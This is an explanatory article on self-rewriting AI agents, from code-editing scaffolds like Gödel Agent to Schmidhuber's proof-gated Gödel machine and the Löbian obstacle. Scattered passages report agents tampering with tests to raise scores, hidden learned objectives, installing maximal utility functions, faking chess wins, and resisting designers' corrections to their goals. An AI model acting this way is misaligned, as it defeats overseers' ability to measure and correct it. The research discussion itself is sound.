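# Self-Rewriting Agents, from the Gödel Machine to Code-Editing AI, and Whether They Become Explicit Utility Maximizers

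## Self-rewriting agents and explicit utility maximizers

A self-rewriting agent is an AI system that can change its own program. As early as 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design more capable successors. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the bad rules by hand (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 needs no user to judge its changes, because it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Since 2023, researchers have built agents in which a language model edits the code around it, and most of these agents keep the edits that do well in tests.

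The Gödel machine starts with an explicit utility function, and every rewrite has to serve it. In newer agents, a trained neural network makes the choices, and the code doesn't have to contain a utility function. Enough self-editing might add one, but telling whether it has requires a fairly strict definition of what it means to have a utility function.

### How a program edits itself

An agent written in Python can read its own source file, write a changed version and start that version in its place. This self-reference creates no paradox, since a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that every general-purpose programming language allows programs that print their own source code. The hard part has always been finding a change worth keeping. Ren and colleagues note that older systems had to search through something like machine code or raw network weights. A language model can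 instead propose the sort of edit a human programmer would make.

A self-rewrite is a change that an agent makes to its own program. Many agents make these changes in their source files. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several that edit their own Python codebase between rounds of benchmark tests. An agent can also change its program while it runs, as Yin, Wang and colleagues showed in *Gödel Agent* (2024). Their agent uses Python, where a running program can list its own functions and replace any of them, which is called monkey patching. At each step, a language model picks one of four actions: read the agent's current code, measure its performance, replace some of the code, or call the improvement routine again. The routine calls itself instead of looping because a function that is already running keeps its old code, and only the next call uses the new code. If an action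 causes an error, the agent drops the rest of its plan and carries the error message into the next step.

This editing reaches only part of a modern agent. The agent's learned core is a foundation model, a large neural network (usually a language model) that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read or revise line by line like code. Around the core runs the scaffold, ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the memory and controls the order of steps. Engineers also call the scaffold a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from the documentation of Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

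Ren and colleagues write an agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. Most code-editing agents change only the scaffold, turning $\Sigma_t$ into $\Sigma_{t+1}$ and leaving $\theta$ unchanged. *SIA* (2026), which presents a system that updates both the weights and the scaffold, describes earlier evolutionary searches over agent code as keeping the model fixed.

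### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but having to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella therefore has the higher expected utility.

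The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet is worth 2, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 8. The walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Someone who writes a utility function therefore commits to much more than a ranking of outcomes.

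An explicit utility maximizer is an agent whose program contains a utility function and which chooses actions by computing which one has the highest expected utility. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this from the much weaker claim that an agent can be described as having a utility function, which they hold is true of any rational agent. In one of their examples, a simple automated taxi brakes whenever the car in front brakes, while a more elaborate one predicts where each action would lead and chooses on that basis. The two may behave identically in normal traffic, because the simple taxi's designer worked out the right action in advance. When it starts to rain, the predicting taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjust everything else accordingly, while somebody has to rewrite the simple taxi's rules.

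Philosophers have made a similar objection about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg with distinguishing between being representable by a utility function and having one, since the same preferences also fit descriptions on which the person doesn't maximize expected utility. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent is an explicit maximizer, and one has to look at how it computes its choices to find out.

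### Three places where a utility function can sit

Even a utility function that somebody really has written down may lie outside the agent.

A utility function can be part of the agent's own decision procedure. Russell and Norvig's standard example is a game-playing program that scores board positions and picks moves that lead to high scores. Without the scoring function, the program could not choose a move. Of the three locations, only this one makes an agent an explicit utility maximizer.

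The explicit utility function can be in the outer loop, the program that runs versions of an agent, scores them and selects among them. Designers usually prevent the agent from editing the outer loop. The outer loop applies the acceptance rule, which is the test a self-rewrite must pass to be kept, such as a proof or a benchmark score. It often also keeps an archive of earlier versions, from which it makes new ones. Some designs also divide the agent into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which edits the agent's code. A known weakness of outer loops is that a version may raise its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, for instance by tampering with the tests. This is usually called reward hacking, though some papers call it objective hacking. A held-out test, which checks the result on tasks not used in the search, catches some of it.

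The utility function can also be in the signal that trains a network. In reinforcement learning, a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) correctly calls choosing a policy this way an instance of maximizing expected utility, but the learning algorithm does the maximizing during training. Once training ends, one could erase $R$ and the network would act as before.

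*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) bases its account on this gap between what a system is optimized for and what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. In one example, an agent is rewarded during training for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red objects rather than doors, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may well head for the red objects.

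A network could also learn to run a search of its own, scoring possible plans against an objective inside its weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The learned objective would be a utility function in a fairly strong sense, but it would not be written in the agent's code, so reading the code would not reveal it. Edits to the scaffold would neither create it nor expose it.

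### A coding agent ranked by test score

mini-swe-agent is about as simple as a working coding agent gets. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the agent itself takes some 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the command line. The scaffold sends the model a description of a software bug. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and appends the output to a growing list of messages, and the model reads the whole list and replies with another command. This goes on until the model finishes or hits a limit on cost or steps.

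The outer loop can rank versions of this agent by the fraction of tasks they solve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. According to SWE-bench, human reviewers checked that each task has a clear description and correct tests. If version A solves 370 tasks and version B solves 380, the outer loop computes scores of 0.74 and 0.76, keeps B and discards A. This score is a valid utility function over agents, and the outer loop maximizes it.

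Version B's code doesn't assign a number to any outcome or compare the expected results of two commands. It runs whatever command the model produces. It may have won because somebody added an instruction to rerun the tests before finishing. After a thousand rounds of selection, the surviving agent may be excellent at fixing bugs and still contain no scoring function, because the outer loop rewards solved tasks regardless of how the agent solves them. Hubinger and colleagues compare such systems to a bottle cap, whose designer searched for a shape that would hold water in, but which does no searching itself.

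The example shows that selection by a utility function can produce an agent that doesn't compute one, but not that it always will. If explicit scoring helped to fix bugs, selection would favour versions that had it. The 100 lines also don't show what happens inside the model when it picks a command.

### Two answers and the evidence for each

One view, the maximizer answer, is that self-rewriting produces explicit utility maximizers. Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument for it in 2008, reasoning that agents able to redesign themselves will make their goals explicit. Another view, the tool answer, is that self-rewriting produces better tools around a learned core, which still makes the choices.

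Good evidence that self-rewriting agents become explicit utility maximizers would be an agent that starts without a written utility function, edits itself, and ends up with code that predicts outcomes, assigns them numbers and takes the action with the best expected score. The agent's choices would also have to depend on those numbers, so that changing the numbers could change what it does. A Gödel machine would not be evidence of this kind even if someone built one, since its designers would have supplied the utility function at the start.

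Some cases will fall in between. An agent might add a small explicit maximizer that works within a single task, such as a routine that drafts ten repairs, runs the tests on each and submits the one that passes the most. Human engineers already build similar routines. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) mentions SWE-Search, which runs a tree search over a coding agent's possible courses of action. If a self-rewriting agent invented such a routine, that would be partial evidence for the maximizer answer. The evidence would be much stronger if the scoring came to govern everything the agent did.

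The tool answer predicts more mundane edits, to file viewers, prompts, memory and error handling. It also predicts that the agent's choices will depend heavily on the model inside the scaffold. There is already some evidence on the first prediction. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven production coding agents and sorted it into seven subsystems, none of them a utility function: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. This is only a baseline, because people designed most of that code, and a seven-part scheme could easily miss a small scoring routine. Barbaste and colleagues also describe a more relevant system, by Lin and colleagues, that evolves scaffolds automatically. It started from an agent with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When Lin and colleagues tested the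 components separately, the gains came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools).

A rising benchmark score supports neither answer by itself, since a better search tool and a newly written utility function could both raise it.

### Five questions for every case

Published systems differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey the field by what a system updates, what feedback it gets, what later versions inherit and what stays under outside control. The survey concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Five similar questions suit the choice between the maximizer answer and the tool answer,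 and Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent shows how they work:

1. What is editable? All of the agent's Python code, including the routine that does the editing.
2. What is fixed? The weights of the language models that it calls.
3. Where is the goal? Partly in a prompt, which asks for something like the highest accuracy on a set of maths problems, and partly in a function $U$ that returns a score for the agent's current way of solving tasks. Yin and colleagues call $U$ a utility function, but it belongs to the task environment and scores the agent from outside.
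4. What is the acceptance rule? Little more than the model's own judgement. The model can see the score, but the published algorithm has no step that throws out an edit for lowering it.
5. What came out? On a set of school maths problems, the version restricted to GPT-3.5 scored 64.2%, against 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, an earlier method that designs agents by a fixed procedure. On three other benchmarks its lead was 1.5 points or less. With the restrictions lifted, the maths score rose to 90.6%, but that version was no longer tied to GPT-3.5, so the jump may owe as much to a stronger model as to better code.

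## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Yin and colleagues named Gödel Agent after the Gödel machine, which has a much stricter rule for accepting rewrites. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and revised the paper until 2006. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, so it exists only as a design and some theorems about it.

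The Gödel machine relies on proofs rather than tests because it has only one lifetime. Measuring how much reward a new version earns over a lifetime would take the whole lifetime, leaving no time to try a second version. If the machine can find a proof that a new version would earn more, it can decide much sooner. Schmidhuber had used tests earlier, in his success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. The algorithm worked on at least one hard task, but it judged each change by its record so far and gave no guarantee about the future.

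### What the machine starts with

The hardware is an ordinary computer that runs once, for $T$ steps. Its entire memory is a string of bits, $s$, which contains a clock, the inputs $x$ from the environment, the outputs $y$ and the software $p$. Some of the inputs are rewards, and $r(t)$ is the reward at step $t$.

The software starts with two parts that share the computing time. One is the initial policy $e(1)$, which reads inputs and writes outputs. It can be any method, good or bad. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* suggests Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to. The other part is the proof searcher, which looks for provably good rewrites of the software.

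A rewrite can change all of $p$, including the policy, the proof searcher and the utility function. It cannot change the hardware, or the clock and the inputs, which only the hardware can change (Schmidhuber, 2009, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*).

The utility function typically has this form:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

The formula defines the utility of being in state $s$ and environment $Env$ as the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Here $\mu$ is the probability distribution of the environment's responses. The designers don't need to know $\mu$, as long as they can specify a set of distributions that contains it. Thinking has a downside under this formula, because the machine can't use the steps it spends looking for proofs to earn rewards.

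Designers can use other utility functions, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average. They can also pose different problems by changing the rewards. For a shortest-route problem, the only reward comes at step $T$ and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest route found. To get a quick answer to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), they would set the reward to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time the machine takes to prove or disprove it.

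### The axioms

The proof searcher reasons from a list of axioms, which the designers write into $p$. They come in six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the number that marks the current place in the program goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and output, and the value of each input. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
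- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may assume only that some computable process produces the inputs, or they may describe a fully predictable world in detail.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits, so that the searcher can prove things about expected rewards without knowing the future.
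- Initial-state axioms record what was in memory at the start, including $p$ itself.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

The fifth group makes the machine self-referential, since $p$ has to contain a complete description of itself. This is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

The goal is therefore text stored in the same memory as the rest of the agent's software. Designers of a Gödel machine have to state it formally, along with all their assumptions about the world, before they switch the machine on.

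### From a candidate program to a rewrite

The searcher doesn't write proofs directly. It runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and these build proofs with a small set of special instructions. A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The technique adds axioms to the proof and applies rules of inference to earlier lines. It has no other way to reason inside the proof, so an invalid step can never get in.
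2. Where useful, it copies the present contents of some part of memory into the proof as a fact with a time attached. Inputs that have already arrived can then serve as evidence. The technique can also establish what a computation produces by running it, which is sometimes faster than deducing the result.
3. It stores a candidate program in a variable that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. Running this program would carry out the rewrite.
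4. It calls an instruction named *check()*, which looks at whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem about the current *switchprog*.

A target theorem has this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0, and the symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The left side is the expected utility if the bit is 1 at time $t_1$ and the machine hands control to *switchprog*. The right side is the expected utility if the bit is 0 and the machine keeps running $p$, including the search for other candidates.

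The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. If too little time is left before $t_1$, *check()* stops and nothing changes. Otherwise it sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and starts *switchprog*. In the initial software, only *check()* can set the bit or start *switchprog*. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies this acceptance rule as a proof-carrying gate.

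The machine can prove the inequality without calculating either expected utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change raises expected utility, even when nobody could calculate how much reward the machine will eventually receive.

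### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left. Its current program spends half its steps on proof search and earns 1 unit of reward for every 100 of the other steps, so it would earn 5,000 units if it never changed. The searcher has found a candidate program that takes 2,000 steps to install, does no proof search, and earns 1 unit for every 50 steps after that. Switching now would earn 998,000 / 50 = 19,960 units.

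That is well above 5,000, but it doesn't yet prove the target theorem, because a machine that carries on without rewriting itself also keeps searching and might find something better. Suppose the axioms also imply that no program in this environment earns faster than 1 unit per 50 steps, and that every rewrite takes at least 2,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. Then waiting can at best lead to an equally good rewrite later.

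If the machine waits 10,000 steps, it spends 5,000 of them on its old policy and earns 50. It then has 990,000 steps left, spends 2,000 on the rewrite and earns 988,000 / 50 = 19,760 with the rest. The total is 19,810, which is 150 less than it would get by switching at once. For a wait of $k$ steps the total is

$$\frac{k}{200} + \frac{998{,}000 - k}{50} = 19{,}960 - 0.015k$$

so any delay at all loses reward. The target theorem follows, and the machine rewrites itself.

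Without the assumption about the length of rewrites, the searcher might, after another 1,000 steps, find an equally fast program that takes only 500 steps to install. Waiting for that program would yield 5 + 998,500 / 50 = 19,975, which is more than 19,960. To prove the target theorem, the machine would then have to show that its searcher won't find such a program soon enough, which is much harder than proving that one program is faster than another.

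Whether the rewrite is worthwhile also depends on the time left. With only 2,500 steps to go, the same rewrite would leave the new program 500 steps to earn 10, while the old program would earn 12.5 over all 2,500.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that, in a specific sense, the Gödel machine avoids the weakness of a greedy program, which takes the first improvement it finds and can get stuck with a mediocre one. The theorem assumes that the axiom system is consistent, so that no contradiction can be derived from it, and that the utility function is formalizable, so that the axioms can express it. Under these assumptions, although a target theorem concerns a single candidate, whenever the machine proves one and rewrites itself, the utility of starting the current *switchprog* is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce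 an alternative.

The proof takes only a few lines. Leaving the switchbit at 0 means the search continues, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every *switchprog* the searcher might find later. If one of them made waiting worthwhile, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it.

The same reasoning covers what happens after the switch, because a rewrite that allowed destructive rewrites later would have a low expected utility on the left-hand side. The machine therefore doesn't need a series of checkers, each supervising changes to the one before, and Schmidhuber describes this as all the meta-levels collapsing into one.

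The theorem protects the machine, though, only if the axioms are true of the machine and its world. Consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) restate the theorem with the same consistency assumption in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. In the worked example, the axiom that nothing earns faster than 1 unit per 50 steps might be wrong, and a program that earns 1 unit per 10 steps might exist. The machine would still prove its target theorem, delete its searcher and earn 19,960, when a better-informed machine might have earned about five times as much.

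"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The new program is compared only with what this particular searcher would have found in the time available, so it may not be the best one for the environment. If a far better program exists but the searcher would need two million steps to find it, and only one million remain, waiting for it is worth nothing and the machine can rightly accept something mediocre. *The New AI*, an overview Schmidhuber wrote around the same time, states more modestly that none of the alternatives a longer search could find is worth waiting for.

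The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments, with some utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem, so it runs its initial program for life. Even a successful rewrite doesn't let the machine solve kinds of problems that were beyond it in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that an agent has improved, as measured by some utility function, from a proof that it can decide tasks outside the class its resources allow.

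Schmidhuber also gives a looser version of the target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$. Under that version the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse.

### Searching for proofs with growing time budgets

Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a time limit and raises the limits in phases, so a technique that never stops cannot block the others. Each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter programs. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, $P(w)$ can be $K^{-l}$ for a technique of length $l$. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique that has $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, then erases that technique's temporary results.

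A technique with probability 1/8, for instance, first runs in phase 3, for one step, then gets two steps in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. A technique with probability 1/1,024 doesn't run until phase 10, when it gets one step. Every technique eventually gets as much time as it needs, and short ones get it sooner.

Schmidhuber proves that if some fast technique can find the proof in $f(k)$ steps, where $k$ measures the difficulty of the task, the whole search needs at most a constant multiple of $f(k)$. The constant is about $1/P(w)$ and doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. Computer scientists often ignore such constants, but this one can be very large. For a technique of ten instructions from a language with 16 instructions, it is $16^{10}$, or about a trillion.

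Constants in the search time affect utility, because wasted steps reduce reward. The searcher is part of $p$, so the machine can prove things about it and rewrite it. A better order for trying techniques, or a faster way of checking them, could cut the constant sharply. The guarantee for the search applies to the searcher that the designers install at the start, which the machine can replace with a better one.

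### The contrast with AIXI(t,l)

Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine most closely with Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which also relies on proofs but cannot edit its proof searcher. It is based on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but AIXI(t,l) could run in principle because it considers only programs of at most length $l$ that take at most $t$ steps per action.

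Each of these programs proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn from then on. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent begins with a long setup phase, in which it generates every string of bits of a chosen length and checks whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates its own reward. In every cycle after that, it runs all the programs that passed and takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates.

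The agent needs an enormous amount of computation. If the proofs have length $l_P$, the setup takes time proportional to $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and each action takes time proportional to $2^l \cdot t$. With programs of up to 100 bits, the agent might have to run about $10^{30}$ of them for a single action.

AIXI(t,l) can never reduce the computation it needs, because its search and selection rule are fixed. A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial policy and then discard it. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the most rewarding behaviour is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXI(t,l) would complete its setup before pressing the lever. If the axioms describe the lever, the Gödel machine may quickly find a short proof that it should abandon the setup and start pressing.

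### Which choices the utility function governs

Rewriting can make a Gödel machine better at serving its utility function, but the designers supply the function itself. A new Gödel machine uses this function only to decide whether to make a particular rewrite or carry on. Its ordinary outputs come from the policy $e$, which could be a fixed list of rules with no expected values in it. The machine is therefore an explicit maximizer when it decides about rewrites, but may not be one otherwise. AIXI(t,l) is closer to the textbook maximizer because it chooses every action by comparing expected rewards.

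Small rewrites can narrow the gap. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. An agent whose policy doesn't already include an evening trip to the supermarket may be able to prove that it should change the policy just enough to set off now, and leave the details of the route for later. The rewrite is then equivalent to an ordinary decision based on the utility function, but the agent can make it only if it finds a proof in time.

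### When the machine may change its utility function

Because the utility axioms are part of $p$, a rewrite can replace them. Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not switch to an easier goal, such as a utility function that awards a million points for doing nothing, because both sides of the target theorem use the present utility function. In the worked example, a machine that adopted the easy goal and then did nothing would collect no further rewards. Its present utility function therefore assigns the change a value of 0, compared with at least 5,000 for carrying on, so the machine could not prove that the change was an improvement.

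The Gödel machine can adopt a new utility function when doing so scores higher under the old one. For example, a simpler function might lead to the same actions but be quicker to compute, which would leave more time for earning rewards. The machine can change its target theorem under the same condition.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on this detail. They compare three kinds of agent that can all change themselves at will:

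- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have by then. One of its best strategies is to install a function that always returns the maximum score.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current function, but predicts its own behaviour as if changes to itself had no effect. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current function and takes into account how a modification would change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out with an optimal policy, every version it turns into will also act optimally by the original function.

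Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command, but a realistic one would not, because it would win fewer games afterwards. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value never chooses to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extend this to agents that break ties arbitrarily.

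The Gödel machine most resembles the realistic agent, because its target theorem applies the current utility function and its axioms allow proofs about what the new code would do. But a Gödel machine usually starts with a poor policy and relies on proofs to avoid mistakes, whereas the theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy.

The protection has two gaps. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The Gödel machine is vulnerable to the same problem. Its software can't write directly to its inputs, but its outputs can affect the part of the world that sends the rewards, and a utility function that adds up reward inputs counts fraudulent rewards too. The second gap is that the machine protects its goal even if the goal is badly written.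 Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist designers who want to correct a mistake in the original utility function.

Zhang and colleagues add that the text of the axioms sits in memory that the machine can rewrite, so only the machine's own evaluation protects it. They argue that an unconditional guarantee would need a barrier outside the program, in hardware or another system that the program cannot write to.

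### When the machine deletes its proof searcher

The rewrite in the worked example removed the proof searcher, and the theorem allows this. Once the machine has proved that further searching isn't worth the time, the searcher only uses up steps. In the lever environment the machine may also delete most of its original software, since it needs only a loop that presses the lever as fast as possible.

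Such a loop contains no utility function or axioms and does not compare options. By the strict definition it is not an explicit utility maximizer, although an explicit utility function was used to justify every rewrite that led to it. It is much like Russell and Norvig's simple taxi, except that an earlier version of the program, rather than a human designer, worked out the right action beforehand. If the lever later stopped producing reward, the loop would keep pressing it, because it can no longer prove that it should do something else.

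Even in the design that relies most on a written utility function, self-rewriting can remove that function as well as improve how the machine pursues it. How often this would happen depends on the environment. Schmidhuber calls the environments that reward such drastic simplification uninteresting. In many cases, he expects the machine to keep looking for proofs and only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs.

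## Why no full Gödel machine has been built

A Gödel machine can change itself only after proving that making a particular rewrite now is worth more than carrying on. Outside toy environments, this is hard to prove for three reasons. Some useful rewrites can't be proven worthwhile from the machine's axioms. The machine also can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, which it often has to do before it can adopt a new version that reasons the same way. And nobody knows how to write axioms about the world, or about a trained neural network, that are both true and strong enough to prove much. The self-trust problem has a large theoretical literature, but the missing axioms are probably the bigger obstacle in practice.

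### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system cannot prove some true statements if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that this limit applies to his machine. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove from its axioms.

Suppose part of a machine's job is to write even numbers greater than 2 as sums of two primes, and a rewrite would save time by deleting the code that handles numbers with no such sum. The deletion is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the machine's axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, then it is true, because they are strong enough to confirm any counterexample. The deletion would then be safe, but the machine couldn't justify it by proving the conjecture.

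But a machine with a finite life only handles numbers up to some size, so it needs the conjecture only for those. It could in principle prove the conjecture for those numbers by checking them one by one, but this might take longer than its whole life. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can settle, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program computes. Taken to the extreme, this would leave only trivial improvements provable, but he answers that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events.

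For a real machine, then, the problem of incompleteness is mostly a problem of limited time and memory. Schmidhuber adds that humans can't do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. This understates the machine's disadvantage, because engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

### Löb's theorem

The self-trust problem comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system $T$ that includes basic arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. $T$ can express the claim that a statement $P$ has a proof in $T$, which logicians write as $\Box P$. Löb's theorem is:

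$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

The formula $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this formula only when it can also prove $P$ itself, though one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every $P$.

If $P$ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, and so that $T$ is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

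The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence about its own provability:

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence $S$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box S \rightarrow P$, "if $S$ has a proof, then $P$".
2. If $S$ has a proof, then $T$ proves $\Box S \rightarrow P$. It can also verify the proof of $S$, so it proves $\Box S$, and the two together yield $P$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \rightarrow \Box P$.
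3. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Combined with step 2, this means that $T$ proves $\Box S \rightarrow P$.
4. That formula is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$. It can verify this proof too, so it proves $\Box S$, and step 3 then gives $P$.

### Approving a successor that uses the same axioms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor with the same design, which can approve another, and so on.

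Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action achieves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that the successor will take only actions that $T$ proves achieve the goal. To conclude that those actions do achieve it, the agent needs $\Box P \rightarrow P$, where $P$ is "this action achieves the goal" and $\Box P$ is "$T$ proves $P$". By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this implication only for actions where it can already prove $P$.

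The agent could still examine every action the successor might take and prove each one good. This can't work if the successor is smarter, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore needs some general reason to trust its successor's reasoning, but Löb's theorem rules out the obvious one.

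Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyze the problem for an agent with a safe default action. An untrusted component suggests an alternative, along with a proof in $T$ that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggestion if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. Its designers can see that it never does worse than the default, provided that whatever $T$ proves is true. The agent can't use the same argument to justify a successor with the same design, because $T$ can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

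The designers also can't add the proviso as an axiom, because $T$ would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the problem without formal logic, using the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. Waiting seems fine to the agent, because its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

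An agent that relies on plain ZFC doesn't trust its later versions in this way, so it presses the button. Any repair has to give agents enough trust to approve good successors, but not so much that they put off acting forever.

### How far the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine's inability to prove its own axioms consistent affects both sides of the target theorem, which compares making a rewrite with continuing to search. If the proposed rewrite is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the present machine can't prove that the new one's proofs will be trustworthy. Continuing to search also means running a proof searcher whose consistency the machine can't prove. An inconsistent searcher could prove anything, including a target theorem for the best possible rewrite. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly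 better than waiting.

However, the argument doesn't block every rewrite. In the worked example with 1,000,000 steps left, the axioms limit how fast any program can earn, including any program an inconsistent searcher might install by luck. The new program also has no searcher that must be trusted, so the machine can still prove its target theorem. The same is true in the lever-pressing environment.

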